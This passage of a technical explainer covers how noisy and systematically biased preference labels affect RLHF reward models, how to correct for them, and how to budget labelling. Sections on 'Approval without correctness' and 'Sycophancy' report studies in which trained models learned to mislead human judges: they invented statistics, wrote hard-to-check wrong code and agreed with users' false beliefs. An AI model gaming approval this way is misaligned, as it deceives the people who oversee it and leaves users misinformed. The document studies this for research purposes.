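*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a version of direct preference optimisation that corrects for flipped labels. The 16% row corresponds to InstructGPT's raters if their errors were independent.

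In the formula, h is the error rate, which is lower than the rate of disagreement. When Anthropic built HH-RLHF, its public dataset of choices between chatbot responses, its researchers agreed with the crowd workers 63% of the time. A developer who used the 37% disagreement rate as h would expect to need 15 times as many labels. But if both groups were equally accurate and erred independently, each was wrong only about 25% of the time, and the developer would need 4 times as many.

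### Models that beat their raters

A model trained on noisy labels can become more accurate than the people who supplied them, because it learns patterns that hold across many items. Suppose the right choice in each of 25 comparisons depends on whether a medical answer gives the dose in the right unit, and raters judge each one correctly 75% of the time. A model that follows the majority of those 25 labels will learn the right rule 99.7% of the time. This works only if the model treats the 25 items as alike and the raters' errors are independent.

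If the same raters label the test set, their errors make the improvement look smaller than it is. When a share h of the test labels is wrong at random, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2h, so a 25% error rate halves it. At that error rate, 200 gold labels are at least as useful as 800 ordinary ones for detecting a small improvement.

### Experiments with added noise

Gao, Alon and Metzler ran the standard early experiment in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). They estimated that 20% to 40% of the preference labels then in use were wrong. To measure the effect of wrong labels, they treated a large reward model's labels as correct, reversed a chosen share of them, and trained a small language model on the resulting labels to summarise posts or hold a conversation. They measured the win rate, which is the share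 of test prompts on which the trained model's response beat the starting model's.

When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each extra 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The formula predicts this kind of curve. Raising h from 10% to 20% makes 1,000 labels worth 360 correct ones instead of 640, which may still be enough. Raising it from 40% to 45% makes them worth 10 instead of 40. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model won more than half its comparisons. Stronger penalties for departing from the starting model generally did not reduce the damage, but discarding low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of noise.

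Newer experiments show that the usual test of a reward model, its accuracy on test pairs, may not reveal the damage from wrong labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. With 10% swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. But the average gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, compared with about 33% for the larger model.

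The Bradley–Terry–Luce formula explains how the score gap can shrink while accuracy barely changes. If 90% of raters prefer one response, a reward model trained on correct labels learns a gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 points. With 20% of labels flipped, the recorded share falls to 74% and the gap to 1.05 points, but the better response still scores higher, so accuracy is the same. With the same flips, even if every rater would reject a response, only 80% of the labels will record that, so the largest gap the model can learn is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points. The model will therefore score a dangerous answer only a little lower than a clumsy one.

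Wu tested the effect on outputs by generating 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and using each reward model to select the highest-scoring response from samples of increasing size. A reward model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than random choice, according to the model trained on the original labels. Its own scores for the selected responses still rose steadily as the samples grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have wrongly concluded that the outputs were improving.

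Random noise can also strengthen an existing bias. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. The model apparently relied more on length, which is easy to learn, as the labels became weaker evidence of quality.

The damage also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between three kinds of noise at the same overall rate, but in all three the better response remained more likely to win each comparison. Wu nearly destroyed the reward signal by reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. People make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so a count of wrong labels may understate the damage.

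Raters are unlikely to notice when their records are swapped. Wu asked 50 people to compare responses and then, in 200 cases, to justify a choice they had not made. They objected in only 9% of cases. A software bug can cause the same problem on a larger scale. Wu reports that people discovered a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset labeled by AI raters, only by inspecting the data months after its release, and that fixing it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

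Published noise rates also need careful reading. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. If those errors were random and equally common in the test set, a perfect model would match about 61% of the test labels. Wu's smaller model matched more than 61% even after he swapped 30% of its training labels. Either the estimate is too high, or the model makes some of the same systematic errors as the raters, which the test counts as correct.

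### A loss that corrects for flips

During training, a loss function measures how badly the model's prediction fits each label, and training lowers the average loss. Chowdhury and colleagues changed the loss so that random flips cancel out on average. If the flip rate h is known, the corrected loss for one comparison is

corrected loss = ((1 − h) × loss for the recorded label − h × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2h)

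Suppose A is the better response, the model gives it an 80% chance of winning, and h is 20%. The ordinary loss is −ln(0.8) = 0.22 for the label "A" and −ln(0.2) = 1.61 for the label "B". The corrected losses are

- if the record shows A: (0.8 × 0.22 − 0.2 × 1.61) / 0.6 = −0.24
- if the record shows B: (0.8 × 1.61 − 0.2 × 0.22) / 0.6 = 2.07

The recorded label is A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the average loss is 0.8 × (−0.24) + 0.2 × 2.07 = 0.22, the same as the model would have had with the correct label. The correction removes the bias that flips cause, but it also moves the two possible losses further apart. The average therefore converges more slowly, and the developer still needs 1/(1 − 2h)² times as many labels.

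Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on film reviews. A model had to continue a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the correct preferences, and the researchers flipped 40% of them. On a scale where 1 is fully positive, the model scored 0.88 after ordinary training on the flipped labels and 0.99 after corrected training, the same as after training on correct labels. When they trained a separate reward model first, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. The conditions were favourable because the researchers knew the flip rate and had removed all the close pairs.

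### When the assumed rate is wrong

If the true flip rate is h but the developer assumes k, the corrected loss behaves as if the labels still had a flip rate of

remaining rate = (h − k) / (1 − 2k)

When correcting for wrong labels, it is safer to assume too low a rate than too high a one. If the true rate is 25% and the developer assumes 10%, the remaining rate is 19%, a small improvement. If the developer assumes 35%, the remaining rate is −33%. On pairs with a clear winner, the model can then keep lowering its loss by widening the score gap, until the developer stops training or a penalty limits the gap.

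Some methods are less sensitive to wrong estimates of the flip rates (how often good responses are marked bad, and bad ones good). *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) corrects the rewards in a training method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Wrong estimates there only scale each training step by a constant factor. The experiments used the same two rates for all prompts.

A developer can estimate the flip rate by comparing a trained reward model's predictions with the labels. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) does this only on comparisons held out of training. Estimates from the training data come out too low because the model has partly memorised the wrong labels and reproduces them. The method also has to assume that fewer than half the labels are flipped, because a flip rate of 30% with one set of preferences produces exactly the same data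 as a rate of 70% with the opposite preferences.

Estimating the overall rate is easier than finding the individual wrong labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate how well anyone could tell a flipped label from a sound one, given a single label per pair and complete knowledge of the true scores. If flipped and sound labels are equally common, the lowest possible chance of a mistake is

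1 / (1 + e^(score gap))

This is 27% for a gap of 1 point, 12% for 2 points and 0.7% for 5 points. On a close pair, a surprising label may reflect a reasonable minority view. No algorithm can determine from one label whether it does, so the developer has to ask another rater.

Luo and colleagues therefore correct only labels that strongly contradict the model. Each label starts with a weight of 1. As the contradiction grows, the weight falls towards ½, at which training ignores the label, and then towards 0, at which training reverses it. When 10% to 30% of labels were flipped, a language model trained this way kept a steady win rate and beat the win rate of a model trained the ordinary way with no labels flipped.

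### Errors that depend on the item

Real raters make more mistakes on some items than on others, so a correction that assumes a single error rate can fail. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Human Preferences Flip* using HH_Golden, a dataset in which the preferred response is usually obvious. They reversed labels based on features such as response length, so that nearly identical pairs tended to have the same error. The table shows a small model's accuracy on correct test labels, in percent.

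| Correct training labels | No correction | One rate for all items | Rate depends on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.9 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| 90 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 99.2 |
| 80 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 98.1 |
| 70 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 99.0 |
| 60 | 58.6 | 56.8 | 98.8 |

(The result in the last column of the first row used other features as well as length.) Without correction, the model was hardly more accurate than its labels, because the errors formed a pattern that it could learn. Assuming a single error rate for all labels helped when errors were rare, but when 40% of labels were wrong, it did slightly worse than no correction. Wrong labels reduced the quality of the model's writing even more. With 10% of labels reversed, the uncorrected model's win rate fell from 87% to 34%.

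Xu and colleagues' own method, in the last column, trains a second, simple model to predict the chance that each label is wrong. The language model first learns from the data for a while, and the second model then learns which features are common among the labels the language model contradicts. Without this first stage, accuracy with 20% of labels reversed fell from 97–99% to 77–85%.

The near-perfect results depend on the developer choosing the right features. The researchers chose which labels to reverse partly by length, and they also gave the correction length as its feature. If raters had instead been wrong about a medical topic, a correction based on length would have missed those errors.

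### When raters share the mistake

Suppose 70% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one. With unlimited labels, the reward model learns that preference exactly and scores the wrong answer ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points higher.

Training then makes the mistake more common in the model's outputs. If training finds the best balance between a high score and staying close to the starting model, the odds of a wrong answer change as follows:

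new odds = old odds × e^(β × score gap)

Here β is the strength of training, which is larger when the penalty for changing the model is weaker. Suppose the starting model gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. With the raters' preference fixed at 70:30, training raises that to 37% when β = 1 and to 76% when β = 3.

Picking the highest-scoring of several responses has a similar effect. If wrong answers always score higher than right ones, the developer gets a wrong answer whenever at least one of the responses is wrong. That happens 59% of the time with four responses and 97% with sixteen.

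### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on imperfect approval would make a model better at convincing people or better at the task. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in the dataset.

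For the reading task, the researchers trained two models. The first used a reward model built on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the second used one built on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for them. A trial had shown that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, close to the 0.63 between one person's ratings and another's.

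The human judges included 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They assessed answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
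|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so its increase can't come from a change in which questions the model got wrong. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance.

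The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so people relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

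Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is the best evidence that the flawed reward, not the training method, caused the problem. The models had only 7 billion parameters and the judges had strict time limits, so the size of the effect may differ for current systems and raters with more time.

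### Sycophancy

Later work has examined the same mechanism in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how it can spread from labels to outputs. The labels that matter are comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, then average:

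bias = average of ln(P(agreeing response wins) / P(correcting response wins))

If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, positive average log-odds in favour of agreement mean that it scores agreement higher than correction on average, and gentle training makes the model more sycophantic. Counting how many pairs agreement wins can give the wrong answer. Suppose raters favour agreement by 55% to 45% on nine pairs out of ten and favour correction by 99% to 1% on the tenth. Agreement wins most of the pairs, but the average log-odds are −0.28, so gentle training would reduce sycophancy. The effect of stronger training depends more on the few highest-scoring responses, so one unusually persuasive false answer could reverse it.

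Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions with a user's false belief added, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score.

Picking the best-scoring response from a larger sample made sycophancy more common on questions where agreement scored higher, and less common on the others. Training on these data evidently favors agreement on some questions and honesty on others.

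Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's false belief. If the second reason matters, people who label answers to their own questions should produce more sycophantic models than independent raters do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief, and calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The developer would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a model in training might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

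### Can a strong model see past weak labels?

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a developer trains a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor. The developer hopes that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge and needs the labels only to learn what task to perform. If so, people could train models to do work that people can't judge reliably. Researchers at OpenAI tested the idea in 2023 by training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 became more accurate than its labels, but it gained much less when the task was to predict which chatbot response people would prefer.

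A common measure of success is the share of the possible improvement that the trained model achieves:

gap recovered = (trained model's accuracy − labels' accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct labels − labels' accuracy)

A model trained on labels that are 80% accurate might reach 90% accuracy itself. If it would have reached 95% with correct labels, it has recovered two-thirds of the gap between 80% and 95%.

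A model can still learn well from labels with random errors. In the film review test, a model trained with 40% of its labels flipped did as well as one trained on correct labels, once the loss accounted for the flips. The method of Luo and colleagues had similar success at error rates of up to 30%. In both cases, correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every kind of item, so the model could still learn the right answers from the data.

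When the errors follow a pattern, ordinary training recovers little. On HH_Golden, the uncorrected model recovered 19% of the gap with 20% of labels reversed, and nothing with 40%. The method with length-dependent error rates recovered almost all of it. The model could learn what people preferred from the correct labels and apply this to the items with wrong ones. This works only if the errors are confined to a recognisable minority of items and the right preference carries over from the others.

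These students were small models and the errors were artificial, so the results are better evidence about error patterns than about the value of a strong student. The score gap of Wu's larger reward model halved only after about twice as many random swaps as the smaller one's, but the two models also had different designs.

If most raters make the same mistake every time a question comes up, the labels contain no correct answers to that question for a model to learn from. The models that Wen and colleagues trained learned to get rewarded without becoming more correct. A strong model might be able to give the right answer and still learn that raters reward a different one.

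A starting model that rarely gives a false answer is partly protected from wrong labels because, by the formula for the odds, training can only multiply the odds that the model starts with. If raters prefer a false answer by 70% to 30% and β is 1, a starting model that gives that answer half the time ends at 70%, but one that gives it 1% of the time ends at only 2.3%. Stronger training weakens this protection, and with β = 3 the second model ends at 11%.

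### Telling the two kinds of error apart

A developer can tell random from systematic error by testing whether the errors behave as chance predicts. The simplest test uses gold items that several raters have labelled independently. If each rater is wrong at random on 25% of items, a majority vote of five should be wrong on about 10%. If the vote is still wrong on 20%, the raters share many of their errors. That may only mean that some items are hard, so the developer should check whether the items the vote got wrong have anything else in common.

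The developer can test directly for a suspected bias by comparing raters' error rates on two sets of gold pairs. Suppose raters are wrong on 35% of 200 pairs in which the shorter response is better, and on 15% of 200 pairs in which the longer one is better. The overall error rate is 25%, but the 20-point difference is nearly five times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The same method can test the effect of a confident tone, the order of the responses or the time of day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit for errors that become correlated when raters' state changes.

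To test labels for sycophancy, the developer can have two groups of raters compare the same two responses to a question, one that agrees with a false belief and one that corrects it. Only one group sees the user state that belief in the question. If that group chooses the agreeing response more often, the user's belief has influenced the labels.

Training runs can also show whether the raters' errors are random or shared. The developer trains reward models on a quarter, a half and all of the labels, then scores each model against both gold labels and the raters' own. If the errors are random, both scores should keep rising until the model reaches its limits. If the raters share an error, the score against their labels can keep rising after the score against gold labels has levelled off or begun to fall. The gold labels must come from people who don't share the raters' mistake, or both scores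 will rise together.

None of these tests shows whether training has taught the model to exploit a weakness that nobody thought to look for. The developer can check for this by repeating the comparison by Wen and colleagues on a small scale. This involves collecting wrong outputs from the model before and after training, mixing them with correct ones, and counting how many of the wrong ones raters accept. If the rate rose from 41% to 65%, as it did in their first reading test, about 70 wrong outputs from each version would usually be enough to detect the increase. The developer should use the same questions for both versions and ensure that no rater sees a question twice.

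## Spending a labelling budget and knowing when to stop

Tests for shared errors use the same rater hours as the labelling itself, so a developer has to budget for both.

### A plan costed in hours

A project that needs a correct label on every item can follow this order:

1. The AI rater labels everything and gives each label a confidence score.
2. Careful judges label a random sample of the low-confidence items and another of the confident ones. These are the gold items.
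3. Raters label the low-confidence gold items, some without help and some with a hint.
4. The developer sets the threshold, sends the items below it to people under whichever condition worked better, and combines their labels by vote.

The fact-checking study supplies most of the figures for costing this plan. In the first wave, Jain and colleagues recruited raters for 800 hours, and unaided raters labelled 25.2 sentences an hour. The researchers kept only each participant's first 28 ratings, which left about 5.5 labels per sentence. A project that kept every rating would have needed

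1,918 × 5.5 / 25.2 = 419 hours

| Plan | Rater hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater alone | 0 | 87.7% |
| People label all 1,918 sentences, 5.5 times each | 419 | 80.6% |
| People label the 280 low-confidence sentences, 5 times each | 56–99 | about 89% |
| The same, with quoted evidence | 95 | about 91% |

The study measured the accuracies and the hourly rates. The hours in the table are calculated from those rates. The last two accuracies are based on the assumption that five labels per sentence do about as well as the slightly different numbers of labels used in the study.

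The estimate ranges from 56 to 99 hours because raters' speed is uncertain. The lower figure uses the rate for the full set, and the upper figure uses 14.2 labels an hour, the average for ten groups that labelled harder sentences. But nine of those groups saw hints, and every hint slowed raters. In the third wave, when three of the four groups saw hints, raters averaged 13.0 labels an hour even on the full set, which includes easy sentences. Hints may therefore explain more of the slow pace than difficulty does, and unaided raters may need closer to 56 hours.

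To compare plans, the developer can calculate the price of each improvement:

hours per extra correct label = labels per item / (labels per hour × (human accuracy − AI accuracy))

Unaided votes were right on 71.3% of the low-confidence sentences given to people, and the AI was right on 60.5% of them, so each extra correct label took between 1.8 and 3.3 hours. With evidence, votes were right on 84.5% and each extra correct label took 1.4 hours, though practice may explain half or more of that improvement.

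The gold items cost extra. If three judges each label 600 items at 25.2 items an hour, they need about 71 hours in total, and careful judges are probably slower. This work would add about 7% to 12% to the cost of routing 20,000 sentences, but it could double the cost of routing 2,000.

The AI rater's error rate gives a first estimate of how many items people will need to label. Lin and colleagues recommend adding a buffer, because a critic that looks for wrong labels will miss some and flag some correct ones. On four of their six datasets, a 10% buffer nearly eliminated the remaining loss of accuracy in models trained on the labels. In the fact-checking study, the AI was wrong on 12.3% of sentences, and the chosen threshold sent 14.6% to people.

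### Where to spend the next hour

One more label on each of the 280 low-confidence sentences takes 11 to 20 hours. The first few labels are usually worth collecting, since voting raised accuracy by about 9 points in the extra round with evidence, but later labels add less. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which used three collections of dialogue that panels had labelled for emotion, a second additional vote improved predictions of the panel's judgement only 32% to 38% as much as the first.

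*Minority Reports* (2025) derives bounds on how many independent raters a majority vote needs to reach a chosen error rate. They imply that each halving of the error rate takes at most about

ln 2 / (−½ ln(4w(1 − w)))

more raters, where w is the chance that one rater is wrong. That is 5 more raters if w is 25% and 34 more if it is 40%. To find out when extra votes have stopped paying, the developer can draw one, three and five labels at random from those already collected on each gold item and compare the accuracy of the votes. Since raters share errors, the curve will level off below 100%.

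Better raters may be worth more than additional ones, but higher pay alone doesn't guarantee better work. When Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' pay for accurate work, unaided accuracy on the low-confidence sentences was 68.9%, versus 67.3% without the bonus, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy rose to 74.1% by the third wave, so keeping experienced raters may be a cheaper way to improve accuracy. To test whether specialists are worth their price, the developer can have them label the same low-confidence gold items as the current raters and check whether they make fewer mistakes.

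A better hint has to help enough to justify the time raters spend reading it. Collecting five labels per sentence took 95 hours when raters were shown evidence. In that time, unaided raters working at 25.2 labels an hour could have supplied eight or nine per sentence. The measurement to watch is the difference between aided and unaided raters working over the same period, which had disappeared by the third wave. Jain and colleagues also found that varying the hint with the AI's confidence worked no better than using one hint throughout.

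The router offered little further gain in that study. In the third wave, raising the threshold from 0.62 to 0.70 increased final accuracy by 0.1 points with unaided raters and 0.2 points with raters given evidence, or about two to four more correct sentences. Once people no longer beat the AI on the next batch of items, further gains need a different signal. The sample of confident gold items shows whether enough errors remain to justify looking for that signal.

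Labelling more items makes sense when the developer wants to test or train a system, because no single label then matters much. If the budget buys N labels, with n on each item, the variance of an estimated average is

(n × variance between items + variance between raters on the same item) / N

For a fixed number of labels, the variance of an estimated average is smallest with one label per item. If the variance is 0.15 between items and 0.10 between labels on the same item, five labels on each of 200 items give 3.4 times the variance of one label on each of 1,000. In simulations in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, spreading a fixed budget over more items also did better in all 15 cases tested, significantly so in 14.

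Spreading the labels over more items doesn't remove systematic errors, however. For a test, adding items no longer helps once the margin of error is smaller than any difference the developer cares about. For training, more labels probably won't help if doubling their number doesn't raise the model's score on gold items.

### Cheap labels and expensive ones

If errors are random, the formula for flipped labels also shows when cheap labels are better value. As training data, one cheap label is worth

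((1 − 2c) / (1 − 2e))²

expensive ones, where c and e are the error rates of the cheap and expensive raters. Suppose crowd workers are wrong 25% of the time and experts 5%. A crowd label is then worth 0.31 of an expert label, so it is the better buy if it costs less than 31% as much. The rule fails if the crowd workers share a mistake.

The best mix of labels also depends on the size of the budget. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, compared correct labels, priced at $1 in a notional currency, with labels from a small model, priced at $0.10. They trained a larger model with 8 billion parameters on the cheap labels first and then on the correct ones. Averaged over five tasks, it was best to spend budgets of up to $64 entirely on cheap labels, budgets of about $256 to $512 on a mixture, and budgets of $1,024 or more entirely on correct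 labels. The model learned the task from cheap labels until more of them made little difference, and the remaining money was then better spent on correct labels.

On three of the tasks, the best accuracy with this method rose by 5 to 7 percentage points with each fourfold increase in the budget, from 70% for $65 to 77% for $257, 82% for $1,025 and 87% for $4,097. These results are now mainly of historical interest. A model with 70 billion parameters needed fewer correct examples than the smaller one, so the budget above which only good labels help may be lower with today's models.

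Google later compared expert labels with crowd labels in a project to detect advertisements that break its rules. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes the procedure using clickbait as an example. A language model first labels a large pool of ads as clickbait or harmless. The developers group similar ads within each label and look for clickbait groups that overlap with harmless ones. They take neighbouring ads with opposite labels from each overlap and send them to experts. They use some of the experts' labels to train the model and the rest to test it, then repeat the process.

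Krause and Chang tested this on two tasks with models of 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters. The table shows agreement with experts, measured by kappa.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model, about 100,000 crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, 250 to 450 expert-labelled ads | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Smaller model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
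| Smaller model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The larger model improved substantially, but it stopped improving after six rounds on the easier task and five on the harder one. It still agreed with experts slightly less than the crowd workers did. The smaller model hardly benefited, so better labels are a poor investment for a model that can't learn from them.

Even so, the saving could be large. Including the test items, pairs of experts labelled about 650 ads for the easier task and 400 for the harder one, or 1,300 and 800 individual labels. Expert labelling would therefore cost less in total unless each expert label cost more than 77 times as much as a crowd label on the easier task, or 125 times as much on the harder one. These experiments reduced the number of training examples about 220-fold to 400-fold. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models that Google uses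 in production.

The experiments don't show how much of the gain came from expertise, because the expert sets also concentrated on borderline ads and contained about 40% rule-breaking ads, compared with about 5% in the crowd sets. Krause and Chang report that labels need a kappa above 0.8 to outperform crowd data reliably. The harder task improved with a kappa of 0.78, so that threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb.

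A developer can also use a small number of human labels to guide a much larger number of machine labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this with 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets. People checked a small share under strict rules that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and to have a language model run any code. Language models labelled further comparisons after seeing similar ones that people had labelled.

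The researchers then trained a reward model on the machine labels and tested it on the human ones. For each human-labelled pair, they looked for more pairs like it. They fetched up to eight if the reward model had chosen wrongly, and otherwise

8 × (1 − probability given to the correct answer), rounded up

A pair that the model got right with 90% probability led to one new pair, and a pair it got right with 60% probability led to four. After eight rounds, the project had about 1 million pairs. Models filtered the rest without further human work, which brought the total to 26 million.

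In a test of the first round, human checking raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for checking by language models alone. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs added another 0.9 points to the gain from their checking. In a later test, 12 million unchecked pairs produced no improvement over the starting model. Today's language models are stronger than the ones that did the checking, so machine checking alone may now produce a larger gain.

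The benefit of human checking depended on what the raters were given. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, the score rose by 0.4 points, which could be due to differences between the sets of pairs they labelled. Adding a description of what a good response needed raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full rules and tools raised it to 3.2. The tools included AI assistants, so the 3.2-point gain is partly evidence about machine hints. A developer would also have to weigh the gain against the extra time each pair takes.

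When a developer only wants to measure a system's average accuracy, the cheap ratings can come from an AI rater that labels every item. People label a random share p, and the developer uses the differences on that share to correct the AI's average. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) examines how to choose p for a fixed budget. For labels scored 0 or 1, minimising the variance gives

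p = √((AI cost / human cost) × D / (V − D))

where D is the share of items on which the AI and human labels differ, and V is the variance of the human labels.

Suppose 80% of sentences are accurate, so V is 0.16, and an AI rating costs 1% as much as a human one. If the AI and human ratings disagree on 5% of sentences (D = 0.05), people should label about 7% of them, and the same precision costs 41% as much as using people alone. If they disagree on 12%, people should label 17%, and the cost rises to 84% of using people alone. As D approaches V, the AI ratings stop helping and people should label everything.

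### When expert help stops working

OpenAI's 2025 HealthBench project found a limit to how much physicians could improve on models' answers. Physicians saw answers from September 2024 models and wrote their own versions, which scored higher than the originals. When the answers came from April 2025 models, the physicians' versions no longer scored higher. A model scored the answers using criteria that physicians had written for each conversation.

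The physicians may have reached the limit of what they could improve in the time they had. The criteria may also have failed to reward their improvements; for example, a useful warning gains no marks if no criterion mentions it. It is less likely that the answers had become as good as possible, since the best model at the time scored only 60% on the full benchmark. But physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion, so nobody knows how many of the remaining marks were attainable.

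A labelling project can investigate a plateau in the same way. If stronger raters, or the same raters with more time, score higher on the same gold items, the raters' skill or time was the limit. If they don't, independent experts can judge the items where the raters and the answer key disagree, without knowing which label came from the key. If the experts agree with the raters about as often as with the key, the gold set is no longer accurate enough to measure improvement.

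If well-informed experts still disagree after discussing an item, it may have no single right answer. The developer should then record the split instead of paying for a tie-break.

The experts in Google's project agreed with one another far more than with the model, so the plateau more likely came from the model or the training method than from the experts. More labels of the same kind would probably not have helped.

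A small gold set can also make progress look like a plateau. Suppose two methods label the same 400 gold items, and on 10% of them one method is right and the other is wrong. The difference in their accuracy then has a standard error of about √(0.10 / 400), or 1.6 percentage points, so a real gain of 2 points could easily go unnoticed.

Before people start work, a pilot with machine labels can show roughly when extra labels will stop improving the results much. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) used one to plan expert comparisons of paintings. Fifty paintings form 1,225 pairs. In the pilot, the ranking from a model's judgements of about half of these pairs had a correlation of 0.986 with the ranking from all of them. The researchers therefore set a budget of 612 comparisons for each category of painting. People may be less consistent than the model and so need more comparisons than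 the pilot suggests.

### Stopping rules

- **Before starting:** Decide the smallest gain worth paying for, and collect enough gold items to detect it.
- **Labels per item:** Stop when two more labels on each item no longer raise the vote's accuracy on gold items by that amount.
- **Expertise:** Stop paying for stronger raters when they make no fewer mistakes on low-confidence gold items.
- **Hints:** Remove a hint when aided raters no longer beat unaided ones over the same period.
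- **Routing:** Stop sending more items when people do no better than the AI on the next batch. Change the router if a random sample of confident labels contains more errors than the project can accept.
- **Training labels:** Stop when doubling their number no longer improves the model on gold items, and check for shared errors before buying any more.
- **Test labels:** Stop when the margin of error is smaller than the difference the test has to detect.
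- **The whole project:** Stop when every remaining option costs more per extra correct label than that label is worth. Measure again if the model, the raters or the kind of item changes.
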